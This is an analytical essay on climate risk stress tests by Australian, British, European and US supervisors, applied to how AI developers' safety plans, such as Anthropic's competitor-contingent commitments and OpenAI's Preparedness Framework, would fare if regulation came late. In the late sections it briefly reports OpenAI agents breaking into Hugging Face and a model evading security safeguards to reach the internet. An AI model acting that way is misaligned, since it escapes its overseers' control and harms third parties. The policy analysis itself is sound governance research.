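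The European Central Bank (ECB) used a similar technique in its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), bringing the physical damage of 2050–2080 forward to 2040 and 2050.

Moving later climate damage into the test period is a reasonable way to make banks consider damage that the test would otherwise not reach, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A loss that the test shows in 2045 is not one that anybody expects in that year. The Bank of England's No Additional Action scenario also assumes both that governments do nothing more and that the climate turns out worse than expected, so the difference between its results and those of the Early Action scenario does not measure the effect of policy alone.

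Even with the damage moved forward, the banks projected loss rates only about 50% above normal under No Additional Action, well below their estimate for Late Action. The Bank's staff had doubts about this result. When they corrected for some of the gaps in the banks' models, losses on corporate loans rose by 40%, and total losses rose to around the same level as under Late Action. The banks had projected lower losses from doing nothing than from acting late largely because they had difficulty modelling physical damage.

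### Europe and the United States

The ECB published its first economy-wide climate test in September 2021. Its staff ran the test on their own data, without input from the banks, and covered more than 4 million companies and 1,600 euro area banks, according to OMFIF's *ECB’s climate stress test reveals threats to financial stability* (2021). They compared an orderly transition, a disorderly one and a hot house world. The ECB found that the average bank's corporate loans would be 8% more likely to default in 2050 in the hot house world than after an orderly transition. The increase is proportional, so a 2% chance of default would become roughly 2.2%. For the most exposed loan portfolios, the ECB estimated that the chance of default would rise by 30% between 2020 and 2050 in the hot house world, five times the average increase.

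In 2022, the ECB had banks calculate their own losses, and 41 produced estimates. One scenario compressed the carbon price rise in the NGFS's Delayed Transition into three years, 2022 to 2024. Another covered a single year with a severe drought and heatwave, and a third covered a single year with severe floods across Europe. The combined losses were around €70 billion. The banks also made 30-year projections for an orderly transition, a delayed transition and unchanged policies. The orderly transition produced lower losses than disorderly action or no action, according to the ECB's *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022). The ECB advised treating these long-term figures as a sign of direction, not a reliable measure of size. A second economy-wide test in 2023 compared faster and slower transitions, and the results again favoured moving quickly.

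The US test was the least suited to studying delay. According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024), six large banks compared Current Policies with Net Zero 2050 from 2023 to 2032. Loans were more likely to default under Net Zero 2050, on average by about 0.3 percentage points for corporate loans and about 1 percentage point for commercial property loans.

The US and European tests measured different things, so the finding that US banks lost less when governments did nothing new does not directly contradict the European one. The US test's ten-year window, like the NGFS's short-term scenarios, leaves out most of the benefits of climate policy. The Federal Reserve also examined storms and floods in a separate part of the exercise, so they did not count against Current Policies. And because the Federal Reserve left out Delayed Transition, its comparison shows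 what strict early policy would cost banks in the first decade but not what waiting would cost them.

In the separate part on physical damage, every bank had to estimate the effect of a hurricane in the Northeast and of a second disaster in another region, which the bank chose for its relevance to its own business. In the most severe version, with no insurance, the shared hurricane raised the average chance of default on commercial property loans in the affected region by about 0.4 percentage points, while the disasters the banks chose raised it by about 2.6 points. The comparison is rough because the portfolios and regions differed, but it suggests that a standard scenario can miss an organisation's weakest point. Asking the organisation to find that point itself is a step towards a reverse stress test, which starts from failure and works back to the causes.

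| Test | Who took part | Scenarios | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA, 2021–22 | 5 banks | Delayed Transition and Current Policies | To 2050 | Business loan losses higher under delay, farm loan losses higher under current policies |
| Bank of England, 2021–22 | 7 banks and building societies, plus insurers | Early, Late and No Additional Action | 30 years | Banks' credit losses 30% higher with late than with early action |
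| ECB, 2021 | Staff calculations for 1,600 banks | Orderly, disorderly and hot house world | To 2050 | Average corporate loans 8% more likely to default in a hot house world than after an orderly transition |
| ECB, 2022, short-term | 41 banks | Sudden carbon price rise, drought and heat, floods | 1 to 3 years | Losses of about €70 billion |
| ECB, 2022, long-term | Banks' own projections | Orderly, delayed and unchanged policy | 30 years | Lowest losses in the orderly transition |
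| Federal Reserve, 2023 | 6 banks | Current Policies and Net Zero 2050 | 10 years | Defaults more likely under Net Zero 2050 |

The three tests that compared an orderly transition with a late one all found that the orderly one cost banks less. But all three took their scenarios from the NGFS, so they do not independently confirm each other. If the NGFS overstated the disruption from late policy, each test would contain the same error. The tests do at least predate the damage estimate that researchers later retracted.

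### The fixed-plan assumption

The designers of a 30-year test must decide what the organisation does during those years. Under the fixed-plan assumption, it cannot change its portfolio or plan during the scenario, which banks call a static balance sheet. In the Bank of England's test, a bank with £1 billion of loans to oil companies at the end of 2020 had to estimate its losses as if it would keep those loans, however high the carbon price rose.

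The rule is meant to show the risk in what a bank is doing today, though nobody expects a bank to behave as the rule assumes. Without the rule, a bank could promise to sell its oil loans in 2029, just before the price rises, and report no losses. The rule also makes banks easier to compare, since differences in their results can't come from how cleverly they say they would react.

The Bank thought that holding balance sheets fixed had probably raised projected losses, because over 30 years firms would find ways to reduce their risks. The assumption suits general insurers particularly badly, because they mostly write one-year contracts and can raise their prices at the next renewal. For credit cards and other consumer loans, the assumption instead lowered projected losses. The riskiest borrowers defaulted early in the scenario and the banks did not replace them, so the remaining customers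 looked safer over time.

A test can also hold a plan fixed and still count some changes that are about to happen. The Bank let participants take account of their large customers' plans for cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, provided that the work was already under way and very likely to be finished. For example, participants could count a power company's half-finished replacement of its coal plants, but not a target the company had only announced.

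APRA ran its test both ways, though its fixed version was looser than the Bank's because banks could replace defaulted loans in a shrinking industry with loans to other industries. In the second version, they could also change how much they lent and to whom, as long as their choices matched changes in the economy. Under Delayed Transition, they cut their lending to coal miners by 90% and to oil and gas producers by 72%. Losses in the eight vulnerable regions fell substantially but stayed well above present levels. Mortgage losses from physical damage hardly changed, which suggests that banks can reduce their exposure to a declining industry more easily than their exposure to physical climate damage.

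A supervisor learns more from running both versions than from running either one alone, because the gap between them estimates how much the organisation depends on being able to adapt. The ECB instead chose the rule according to the length of the scenario. It fixed balance sheets for its three-year scenario and let banks adjust them over 30 years, over which fixed balance sheets would be implausible. The designers of an AI test would face the same choice over a much shorter period, since Anthropic rewrote its safety policy less than three years after first publishing it.

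### How firms said they would respond

The Bank of England asked firms to estimate their losses in three climate scenarios and to say what they would do in each. It found that firms generally did not tailor their plans to the scenarios. Most followed the net-zero plans they had already published. Banks planned to cut lending to much the same industries in all three scenarios, including the one in which governments did nothing further about climate change. They did add some responses to physical damage, such as lending less against homes at risk of flooding.

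The ECB's (2022) summary of its findings also reports that banks lacked robust long-term strategies and differentiated little between possible futures. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test* reports that banks tended to cut lending to the most polluting sectors and support cleaner businesses, but proposed little else.

The banks' plans stayed the same in every scenario, probably because the banks had written them with one future in mind. An unchanged plan can be a good one if it works in every scenario, but cutting loans to oil companies protects a bank only against a high carbon price and does nothing for its mortgages on a flood plain. The loss estimates alone would not have revealed this, because the fixed-plan assumption excluded the banks' intentions.

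Some firms also relied on governments to help in scenarios where governments had failed to act. Several Australian banks told APRA that they would keep lending in badly affected regions, but they had assumed some public support there and might lend less without it. British banks and insurers wanted to continue Flood Re, a scheme that makes flood insurance affordable for high-risk homes and is due to end in 2039. This reliance is not unreasonable, because a government that neglects emissions might still pay for flood defences. But part of the banks' resilience came from policies that the scenarios did not contain. An AI developer would be making a similar assumption if its plan for late regulation relied on a government agency stepping in during an emergency.

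### When every firm makes the same move

In February 2022, the Bank of England sent the firms a second round of questions. It told them to assume that their competitors were responding in much the same way and, separately, that their losses would be twice as large as they had projected. Some of the firms' plans then looked much less practical.

A bank that stops lending to a small engineering company that supplies parts to oil refineries reduces its own risk if another bank refinances the loan. But if every bank stops lending in the same year, the company can't refinance and fails, and the first bank takes the loss it was trying to avoid. In the second round, banks conceded that they might not be able to withdraw credit from smaller borrowers without causing insolvencies. They also recognised that green lending would be less profitable if they all competed for the same projects.

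The wider economy might also run short of energy if lenders and insurers abandoned fossil fuel producers faster than companies could build renewable power. Some polluting companies need loans to buy cleaner equipment, so if banks lent less to polluting industries in general, they could slow the transition their plans were supposed to support.

Insurers' precautions against flood losses can increase banks' losses. An insurer whose claims are rising will sensibly raise its prices or stop covering the most exposed homes. Insurers' responses implied that about 7% of the UK households they currently cover could end up without insurance under the No Additional Action scenario. Those households would find it harder to remortgage, because banks are reluctant to lend against uninsurable homes. Their homes would lose value, and they could be stuck on the higher interest rates that apply when a mortgage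 deal ends. 10% of the postcode areas the banks analysed accounted for 45% of the mortgage losses.

The Bank's loss figures leave most of this out, because the economic path in the No Additional Action scenario did not explicitly allow for the effects of households and businesses losing access to credit and insurance. The second round therefore uncovered a source of harm that the first had not counted. The Bank did not need a new climate model to find it. It asked each firm what the others would do, which the firms had not asked themselves. The answers varied in quality, and the Bank judged some of them incoherent.

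### Ten different answers

Banks in the Bank of England's exercise often disagreed about the same customer. When several had lent to one company, the highest estimated loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest. The estimates differed partly because the banks had made different kinds of loans, and partly because they disagreed about how far the company would carry out its plans to cut emissions. Using the lowest estimate for each shared customer would have reduced projected losses on those customers under Early Action to about a fifth of the submitted figure, while using the highest would have more than doubled them.

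The US pilot showed a similar spread. For companies that borrowed from several banks, the banks' estimates of the transition's effect on the chance of default differed by more than 1 percentage point for over a fifth of the loans and by more than 5 points for almost 6%. The Federal Reserve did not independently verify the banks' figures. APRA judged that its five banks disagreed more because of differences in methods, data and experience than because of differences in what they owned.

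Disagreement on this scale makes the cash totals unreliable. The £110 billion is a sum of estimates that could each be several times too high or too low, and the errors may not cancel out. The comparison between early and late action is probably more reliable, because each bank used its own method for both scenarios. A bank that is too optimistic about its oil company customers will be too optimistic in both, so much of that error cancels out when the scenarios are compared.

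Supervisors could have reduced the spread by prescribing a single method, but the Bank gave firms room to choose because it wanted them to build their own expertise. The Federal Reserve described the same trade-off: standard methods make results comparable but may hide risks specific to one bank. A single method would also have hidden some of the uncertainty, much as shared assumptions do in the NGFS's three energy models.

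Many firms relied on the same few outside suppliers for their models. The US banks said they could not properly check these models, which were proprietary and had little historical data behind them. In the UK, insurers able to find the weaknesses in a supplier's model and adjust it typically estimated much higher losses than those that used the model unchanged.

### Were the tests too mild?

Some of the strongest criticism of the results came from the supervisors who had commissioned them. The ECB said that its figure of €70 billion "significantly understates the actual risk". The loans and investments it tested made up only about a third of the 41 banks' total exposures. The banks' models captured climate effects only crudely, and in many cases their default estimates hardly changed in response to the scenarios' shocks. The ECB also did not impose the corrections that supervisors can make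 to banks' own figures.

The ECB's climate scenario included no economic downturn. The EU economy still grew by 7.4% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 10.5% in the baseline. An ordinary stress test is much harsher. The one in 2021 produced almost €400 billion of credit and market losses across 50 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary test covered more banks and more of their assets. But a bank that faced a sudden carbon price during a recession would lose more than the climate test showed.

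The six US banks had a similar complaint. Most of them regarded Current Policies and Net Zero 2050 as orderly scenarios rather than stress scenarios, and saw little difference between them over ten years. The carbon price rose sharply in Net Zero 2050, but unemployment, growth and other economic conditions stayed benign. The banks' credit models respond mainly to those conditions, so the overall effect was small. Most of the banks had also adjusted only the inputs to their existing models, which assumes that borrowers in a transformed economy will behave as they did in the past.

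The UK exercise was more severe, with a recession and accelerated warming, but it left out some large risks. It did not cover banks' trading losses, or the effect of climate change on death rates, which matters to life insurers. None of its scenarios included wars or mass migration. Where the Bank of England's staff checked the firms' work, they mostly found that the firms had underestimated losses. For example, general insurers expected average yearly losses in the UK to rise by about 50% under No Additional Action, but the staff calculated that the increase could be up to four times as large.

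Assuming fixed balance sheets, however, probably inflated the losses. This does not offset the understatement in the European total, because the ECB's three-year scenario gave banks little time to change their lending anyway. Overall, the evidence suggests the tests understated losses, though nobody can say by how much.

Supervisors replied that these were learning exercises. The ECB said it would consider adding a severe downturn to later tests, according to Sustainable Investor. APRA argued that gaps in the data were no reason to delay, since banks could start with what they had and improve as they went. That is a fair defence of running the tests, but a weaker defence of the reassurance some supervisors drew from them. APRA concluded that severe stress was unlikely, and the Bank of England concluded that firms should be able to bear the costs of the transition without substantial damage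 to their capital. Both relied on the firms' own projections. If these are too rough to set capital requirements, they are also too rough to show that the existing requirements are enough.

### What changed at the firms

The clearest effect was on firms' ability to analyse climate risk. The share of banks in the ECB's exercises that ran their own climate stress tests rose from 25% in 2021 to 40% in 2022, according to Mondaq's *ECB 2022 climate stress test calls European banks to action*. Australian banks told APRA that the test had sped up their work on climate risk and spread it beyond the few specialists who had handled it. In the UK, banks and insurers had to ask large customers about their emissions and plans, and the Bank of England credited the exercise with spurring improvements. US banks said they intended to keep investing in data and models.

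Much of this evidence comes from what firms told their own supervisors, who had made clear that they wanted progress. Banks were also under pressure from investors and new disclosure rules during those years, so they might have built many of the same tools without any test. The ECB also found that around 60% of banks had no well-integrated system for climate stress testing, and most of those expected to take years to add one.

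There is much less evidence that the tests changed lending. The 90% cut in loans to coal miners occurred only in the banks' modelling of a scenario. The British banks' planned cuts came mostly from commitments they had made before the test, so even if their lending to oil producers later fell, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the test.

The tests also gave firms little direct reason to change, because none of the supervisors used the results to raise a bank's capital requirement. The ECB used its judgement, not a formula, to take its findings into account in its annual review of each bank, and the Bank of England gave firms individual feedback. This can still put some pressure on firms, because a supervisor who finds a bank's risk management poor can keep asking about it for years, but only if the supervisor stays interested. In the US, the Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January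 2025, and that October it joined the other federal bank regulators in withdrawing their guidance on how large banks should manage climate risk. An American bank that had built up its climate team mainly to satisfy its supervisors then had much less reason to keep it.

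## What AI safety plans assume about governments and competitors

The climate tests examined loans, investments and insurance contracts, but an AI developer's safety plan is mostly a list of promises. Some of these promises hold whatever happens outside the company. Others apply only if rivals behave in a certain way, or make sense only if governments act. A test of the plan has to examine these conditions, because late regulation does much of its damage by affecting whether they are met.

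### Promises with and without conditions

An unconditional promise applies whatever governments or competitors do. For example, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must set out the dangers of the company's models, its protections against them and its reasons for going ahead.

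A competitor-contingent commitment applies only if rival developers are behind or taking comparable precautions. For example, Anthropic promises to hold back its most capable models until their protections match those of its competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that all of these competitors have catastrophic risk under control.

An aspirational promise is a goal that a developer hopes to reach but does not commit to reaching. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research should protect its models from theft, even by people working for leading states. Anthropic will argue for this standard and work towards it, but it says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

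Distinguishing aspirations from commitments in real plans takes some judgement. Anthropic says it "will work toward" regular outside review of its Risk Reports, which is an aspiration. But it commits to an outside review whenever a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

Even an unconditional promise lasts only as long as the policy that contains it. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023. A test that assumes a fixed plan would therefore have to use one version.

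### What Anthropic leaves to the whole industry

Anthropic lists four capability thresholds, with its own plans for each in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. The plans and recommendations differ more at the more dangerous thresholds.

Anthropic's first threshold covers AI that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company expects to meet its own recommendation for this threshold continuously, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The next threshold covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind. For this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. Its recommendation is stricter than these plans and would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels.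 A separate threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the work of the organisation using them.

The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is widest for AI that automates research. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and internal red-teaming that outperforms the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including a state-backed team or the company's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. A company could complete all the planned work without achieving that result. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects, which met its goal at the time but did not yet make any model safer from theft.

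Anthropic thinks the best way to close this gap is for third parties to govern all leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Where governments do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could fill part of this role by agreement.

The security recommendations also depend on regulation. Anthropic would base the required level of protection on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as potential thieves. If no such regime is established, there are more possible attackers and the recommended security is harder to achieve.

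Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI describes them, required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. On paper, Anthropic would have had to pause in that situation even without regulation. Since February 2026, whether it must pause has depended on its competitors.

### When Anthropic must delay

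Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either commitment.

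| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
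| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close and has weak protections | Nothing specific | No |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. Suppose that in 2028 Anthropic builds a model that can replace its research staff. A rival is two months behind and barely monitors its systems, and no law requires either company to do better. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the rival's protections are weak. The third might apply if the rival were good at one thing, but it would not require a delay. Anthropic would still have to publish a Risk Report and carry out the measures in its own plan.

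A binding law could change the answer. If the rival had to show that its model was safe before using it, Anthropic might have the evidence it needs for the second commitment, and would then have to match the rival or wait. The law would therefore restrain competitors directly and could also bring one of Anthropic's own commitments into effect, so a three-year delay in the law would delay both.

The second commitment applies only if every company with a highly capable model has good protections, so one careless competitor is enough to make it lapse. Suppose four close rivals each have an 80% chance of meeting the standard. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four meet it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With eight rivals, it is about 17%. A law that applies to every company would raise all these chances together, so it could do more for this commitment than a large improvement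 at a single company.

The first commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic has a "significant" lead. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs ten months to make its model safe, its rival catches up four months before the work is finished. The duty to delay ends by then, and probably sooner, because a shrinking lead stops being significant before it disappears. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the duty to delay would usually last a few months at most.

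Missing information about competitors also makes a delay less likely. The first commitment requires "clear evidence" about them and the second requires "strong evidence", so neither applies if Anthropic can't tell what they are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement.

Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases that the appendix does not cover. The April revision made explicit that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. An employee or a board member could cite these statements in an argument about a dangerous model, but the company would still have kept its word if it seriously considered a pause and decided against it. A tester therefore could not count on a pause in the fourth situation, and should work out what happens with and without one.

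### The marginal risk argument

In that situation, Anthropic might justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose the same risk. This is called a marginal risk argument, and it can be true and still lead to a bad result.

Suppose five developers offer similar models, and a determined attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards on each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to 94%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only 3 percentage points, but the five could reduce the danger much more by acting together. If they all improved their safeguards so that each attempt had a 5% chance, the attacker's overall chance would fall to about 23%.

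Anthropic limits its own use of the marginal risk argument. If it decides that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must use its Risk Report to compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision and describe the benefits of continuing. The report must also cover what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

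This makes the argument harder to use quietly. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. However, extra approval may not change the decision, because the board would face the same competitors and the same absence of law. Anthropic also decides for itself whether marginal risk played a "major role".

Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from a rival's dangerous model is unavoidable if the rival would release it whatever anyone else did. But if the rival is hurrying because Anthropic is hurrying, some of that risk is avoidable, and Anthropic should not subtract it when calculating its own marginal risk.

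### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safety requirements in response to rivals' releases. When OpenAI introduced version 2 in April 2025, it said that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

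Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out the clause. Its conditions are stricter than the clause alone suggests, but the requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. The requirement not to increase overall risk could also fail to restrain OpenAI, since a marginal risk argument could satisfy it. With the numbers above, if one developer removed all its safeguards while the other four stayed at 50%, the attacker's chance would rise from 97% to 100%, an increase the developer might not consider meaningful.

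Anthropic has no general duty to delay unless evidence about its rivals creates one, while OpenAI's requirements apply until evidence about its rivals lets it loosen them. OpenAI's wording is therefore stronger when both companies know very little about their competitors. This matters because OpenAI makes many safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

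OpenAI's version may not last. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the document dated from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act, and it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A test has to distinguish between them, because only the Frontier Governance Framework rests on a legal duty.

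Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, since updated. It argued that some protections have much less benefit to society if only one developer adopts them, and warned that its use of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The condition wasn't tied to a particular kind of model or act by a rival, so a tester would have had to guess how many other companies needed to adopt similar procedures.

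Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also of February 2025, instead defined its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, compared with existing tools. This builds the marginal risk argument into the threshold. If a competitor carelessly released a model that could guide a large cyberattack, a similar model from Meta would no longer be unique and might not cross the threshold, in which case nobody at Meta would have to approve an exception. Without regulation, one bad release could lower the standard at every company that measured risk this way.

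### What the wording permits

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* reads such clauses systematically using affordance analysis, a method from the study of how objects and technologies shape behaviour. A door handle, for example, encourages people to pull, and a lock refuses entry to anyone without a key. The researchers asked whether OpenAI's text requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows each action, and for whom and in what circumstances. They then compared the risks the framework covers with the AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

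Researchers found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks. It encourages the company to deploy systems with what OpenAI calls medium capability for enabling severe harm, and it allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. OpenAI defines severe harm to include the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The researchers concluded that the framework guarantees no particular protection.

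The finding about coverage is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the framework for a few extreme dangers and handles others elsewhere. The finding about the chief executive matters more when testing the plan against delayed regulation. If one person can approve an exception, how well the plan holds up under commercial pressure depends on that person's judgement. Reading the framework closely can't reveal how that person would decide, and a company may be more careful than its rules require.

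The method could also help test Anthropic's Appendix A, which requires a delay in the first two situations. If Anthropic has a close and careless rival, the company may either pause or continue. Like a bank stress test, a test of an AI plan should not assume that managers will make the most cautious choice the rules permit.

### The delays of 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026 although no law required it. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It halted more work in September after an internal model evaded security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors.

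On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards those proposals. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

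Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and that the company itself decides which research falls into those categories. It adds that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, and the rest depends on Congress.

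His earlier plan has a similar structure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), from September, proposed three steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators access to its work similar to that of employees. The second, common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, requires other companies to take part. Some of that coordination would also be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third requires agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. If governments do nothing, the first step can still go ahead, but the second is severely weakened and the third is blocked.

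Critics doubt how much the voluntary steps prove. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a broader criticism in September after an earlier round of slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

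For a scenario test, predictability matters more than motive. The Bank of England's rule for customers' plans excluded anything customers had only announced. Under that rule, a test could count the six-week delay because it has already begun. The 14-day wait is harder to classify because Amodei calls it an experiment and has not yet made it formal policy. It would be rash to assume it will still exist in 2030.

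### Is a lone pause worse than no pause?

Anthropic begins its case for conditional promises by claiming that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, not just one. This is plausible for deliberate misuse, since attackers can switch models, but less convincing for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI evaluation. Better containment at OpenAI would have helped whatever other companies did, so a developer can't use its rivals' conduct to excuse poor control of its own systems.

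The case also assumes that other developers would continue if one stopped. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. However, the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for the lead induces other companies to race too. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead accelerates the field. A careful developer that paused might therefore slow its competitors somewhat, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

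Anthropic argues that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others. Amodei calls this influence the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. He admits that this also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic still had enough influence in November for its proposals to receive wide attention. Losing a few months therefore seems tolerable, but a pause of several years could be very different.

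The last step is the assumption that the developers who continue would be less careful than the one that pauses. This may be true of some of Anthropic's rivals, but every developer has a reason to believe it is more careful than the others. If five companies each conclude that the other four are less responsible, none of them pauses. thezvi also doubts that being the most careful is enough, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

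Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended a related position in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but that he was less certain about a partial pause. Someone can oppose a lone pause without being complacent about the danger, because they may think that AI is moving far too fast and still expect a pause by only some developers to help the wrong ones. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, so he has a personal stake in the question, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

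Supporters of conditional promises can add that these give rivals a reason to improve, because a company can be careful without falling behind if it knows the others will match its precautions. But suppose that two developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards if the other has them. Both keep their promise if both have strong safeguards, and both also keep it if neither does. The promises could therefore keep strong safeguards in place, but only after one developer adopts them first or a law makes both adopt them. Tech Trenches makes the point more bluntly about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

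The argument works fairly well against an open-ended promise to stop alone, which could take a careful developer out of the field for years and leave the danger in place. It is much weaker against a promise to wait for a short, fixed time whatever rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays of weeks in 2026 and remained among the leading developers. A firm minimum delay in the fourth row of the table would have some downside for Anthropic, but it would make the plan definite for the case where regulation is missing.

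Amodei makes one promise that does not mention rivals. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise this or why it would then follow through. The promise would also be hard to test for the same reason, because it depends on Anthropic's belief and specifies no date, measurement or outside judge.

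### Writing the assumptions down

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the hidden assumptions in their AI evaluations. A developer that relies on a test to show that its model is safe assumes, for example, that it has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that its staff drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot be justified well at present, and that developers should have to halt if the justification is inadequate.

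Their list concerns the evaluations, but developers could treat their political and commercial assumptions in the same way. The hypothetical developer that left outside testing to a future law would have to state that it expected the law in January 2028, why it expected it then, and what it would do if the law had not arrived. A company with a clause like Anthropic's would name the competitors it was watching, the evidence it would count as strong, and the date of its next review. Anthropic already has to provide some of this if it relies on marginal risk, but by then it has a finished model and a reason to use it, so publishing the assumptions before the model exists would be more useful.

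Barnett and Thiergart's proposal has the same weakness it would expose in other plans, because it relies on a regulator to demand the declarations and to halt development when they are poor. If regulation is late, developers would have to make the declarations voluntarily. That would at least be a small burden compared with a pause, and a developer could do it without waiting for its rivals.

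## Defining a current-policy scenario for AI

A test of a safety plan needs a baseline, because a law can only be late or missing by comparison with the rules that exist now. Assuming that present practice continues is too vague, as "business as usual" was in climate modelling, so a tester has to choose a cut-off date and decide whether to count laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. The tester must also make assumptions about how strictly authorities enforce the rules and what happens to companies' voluntary precautions.

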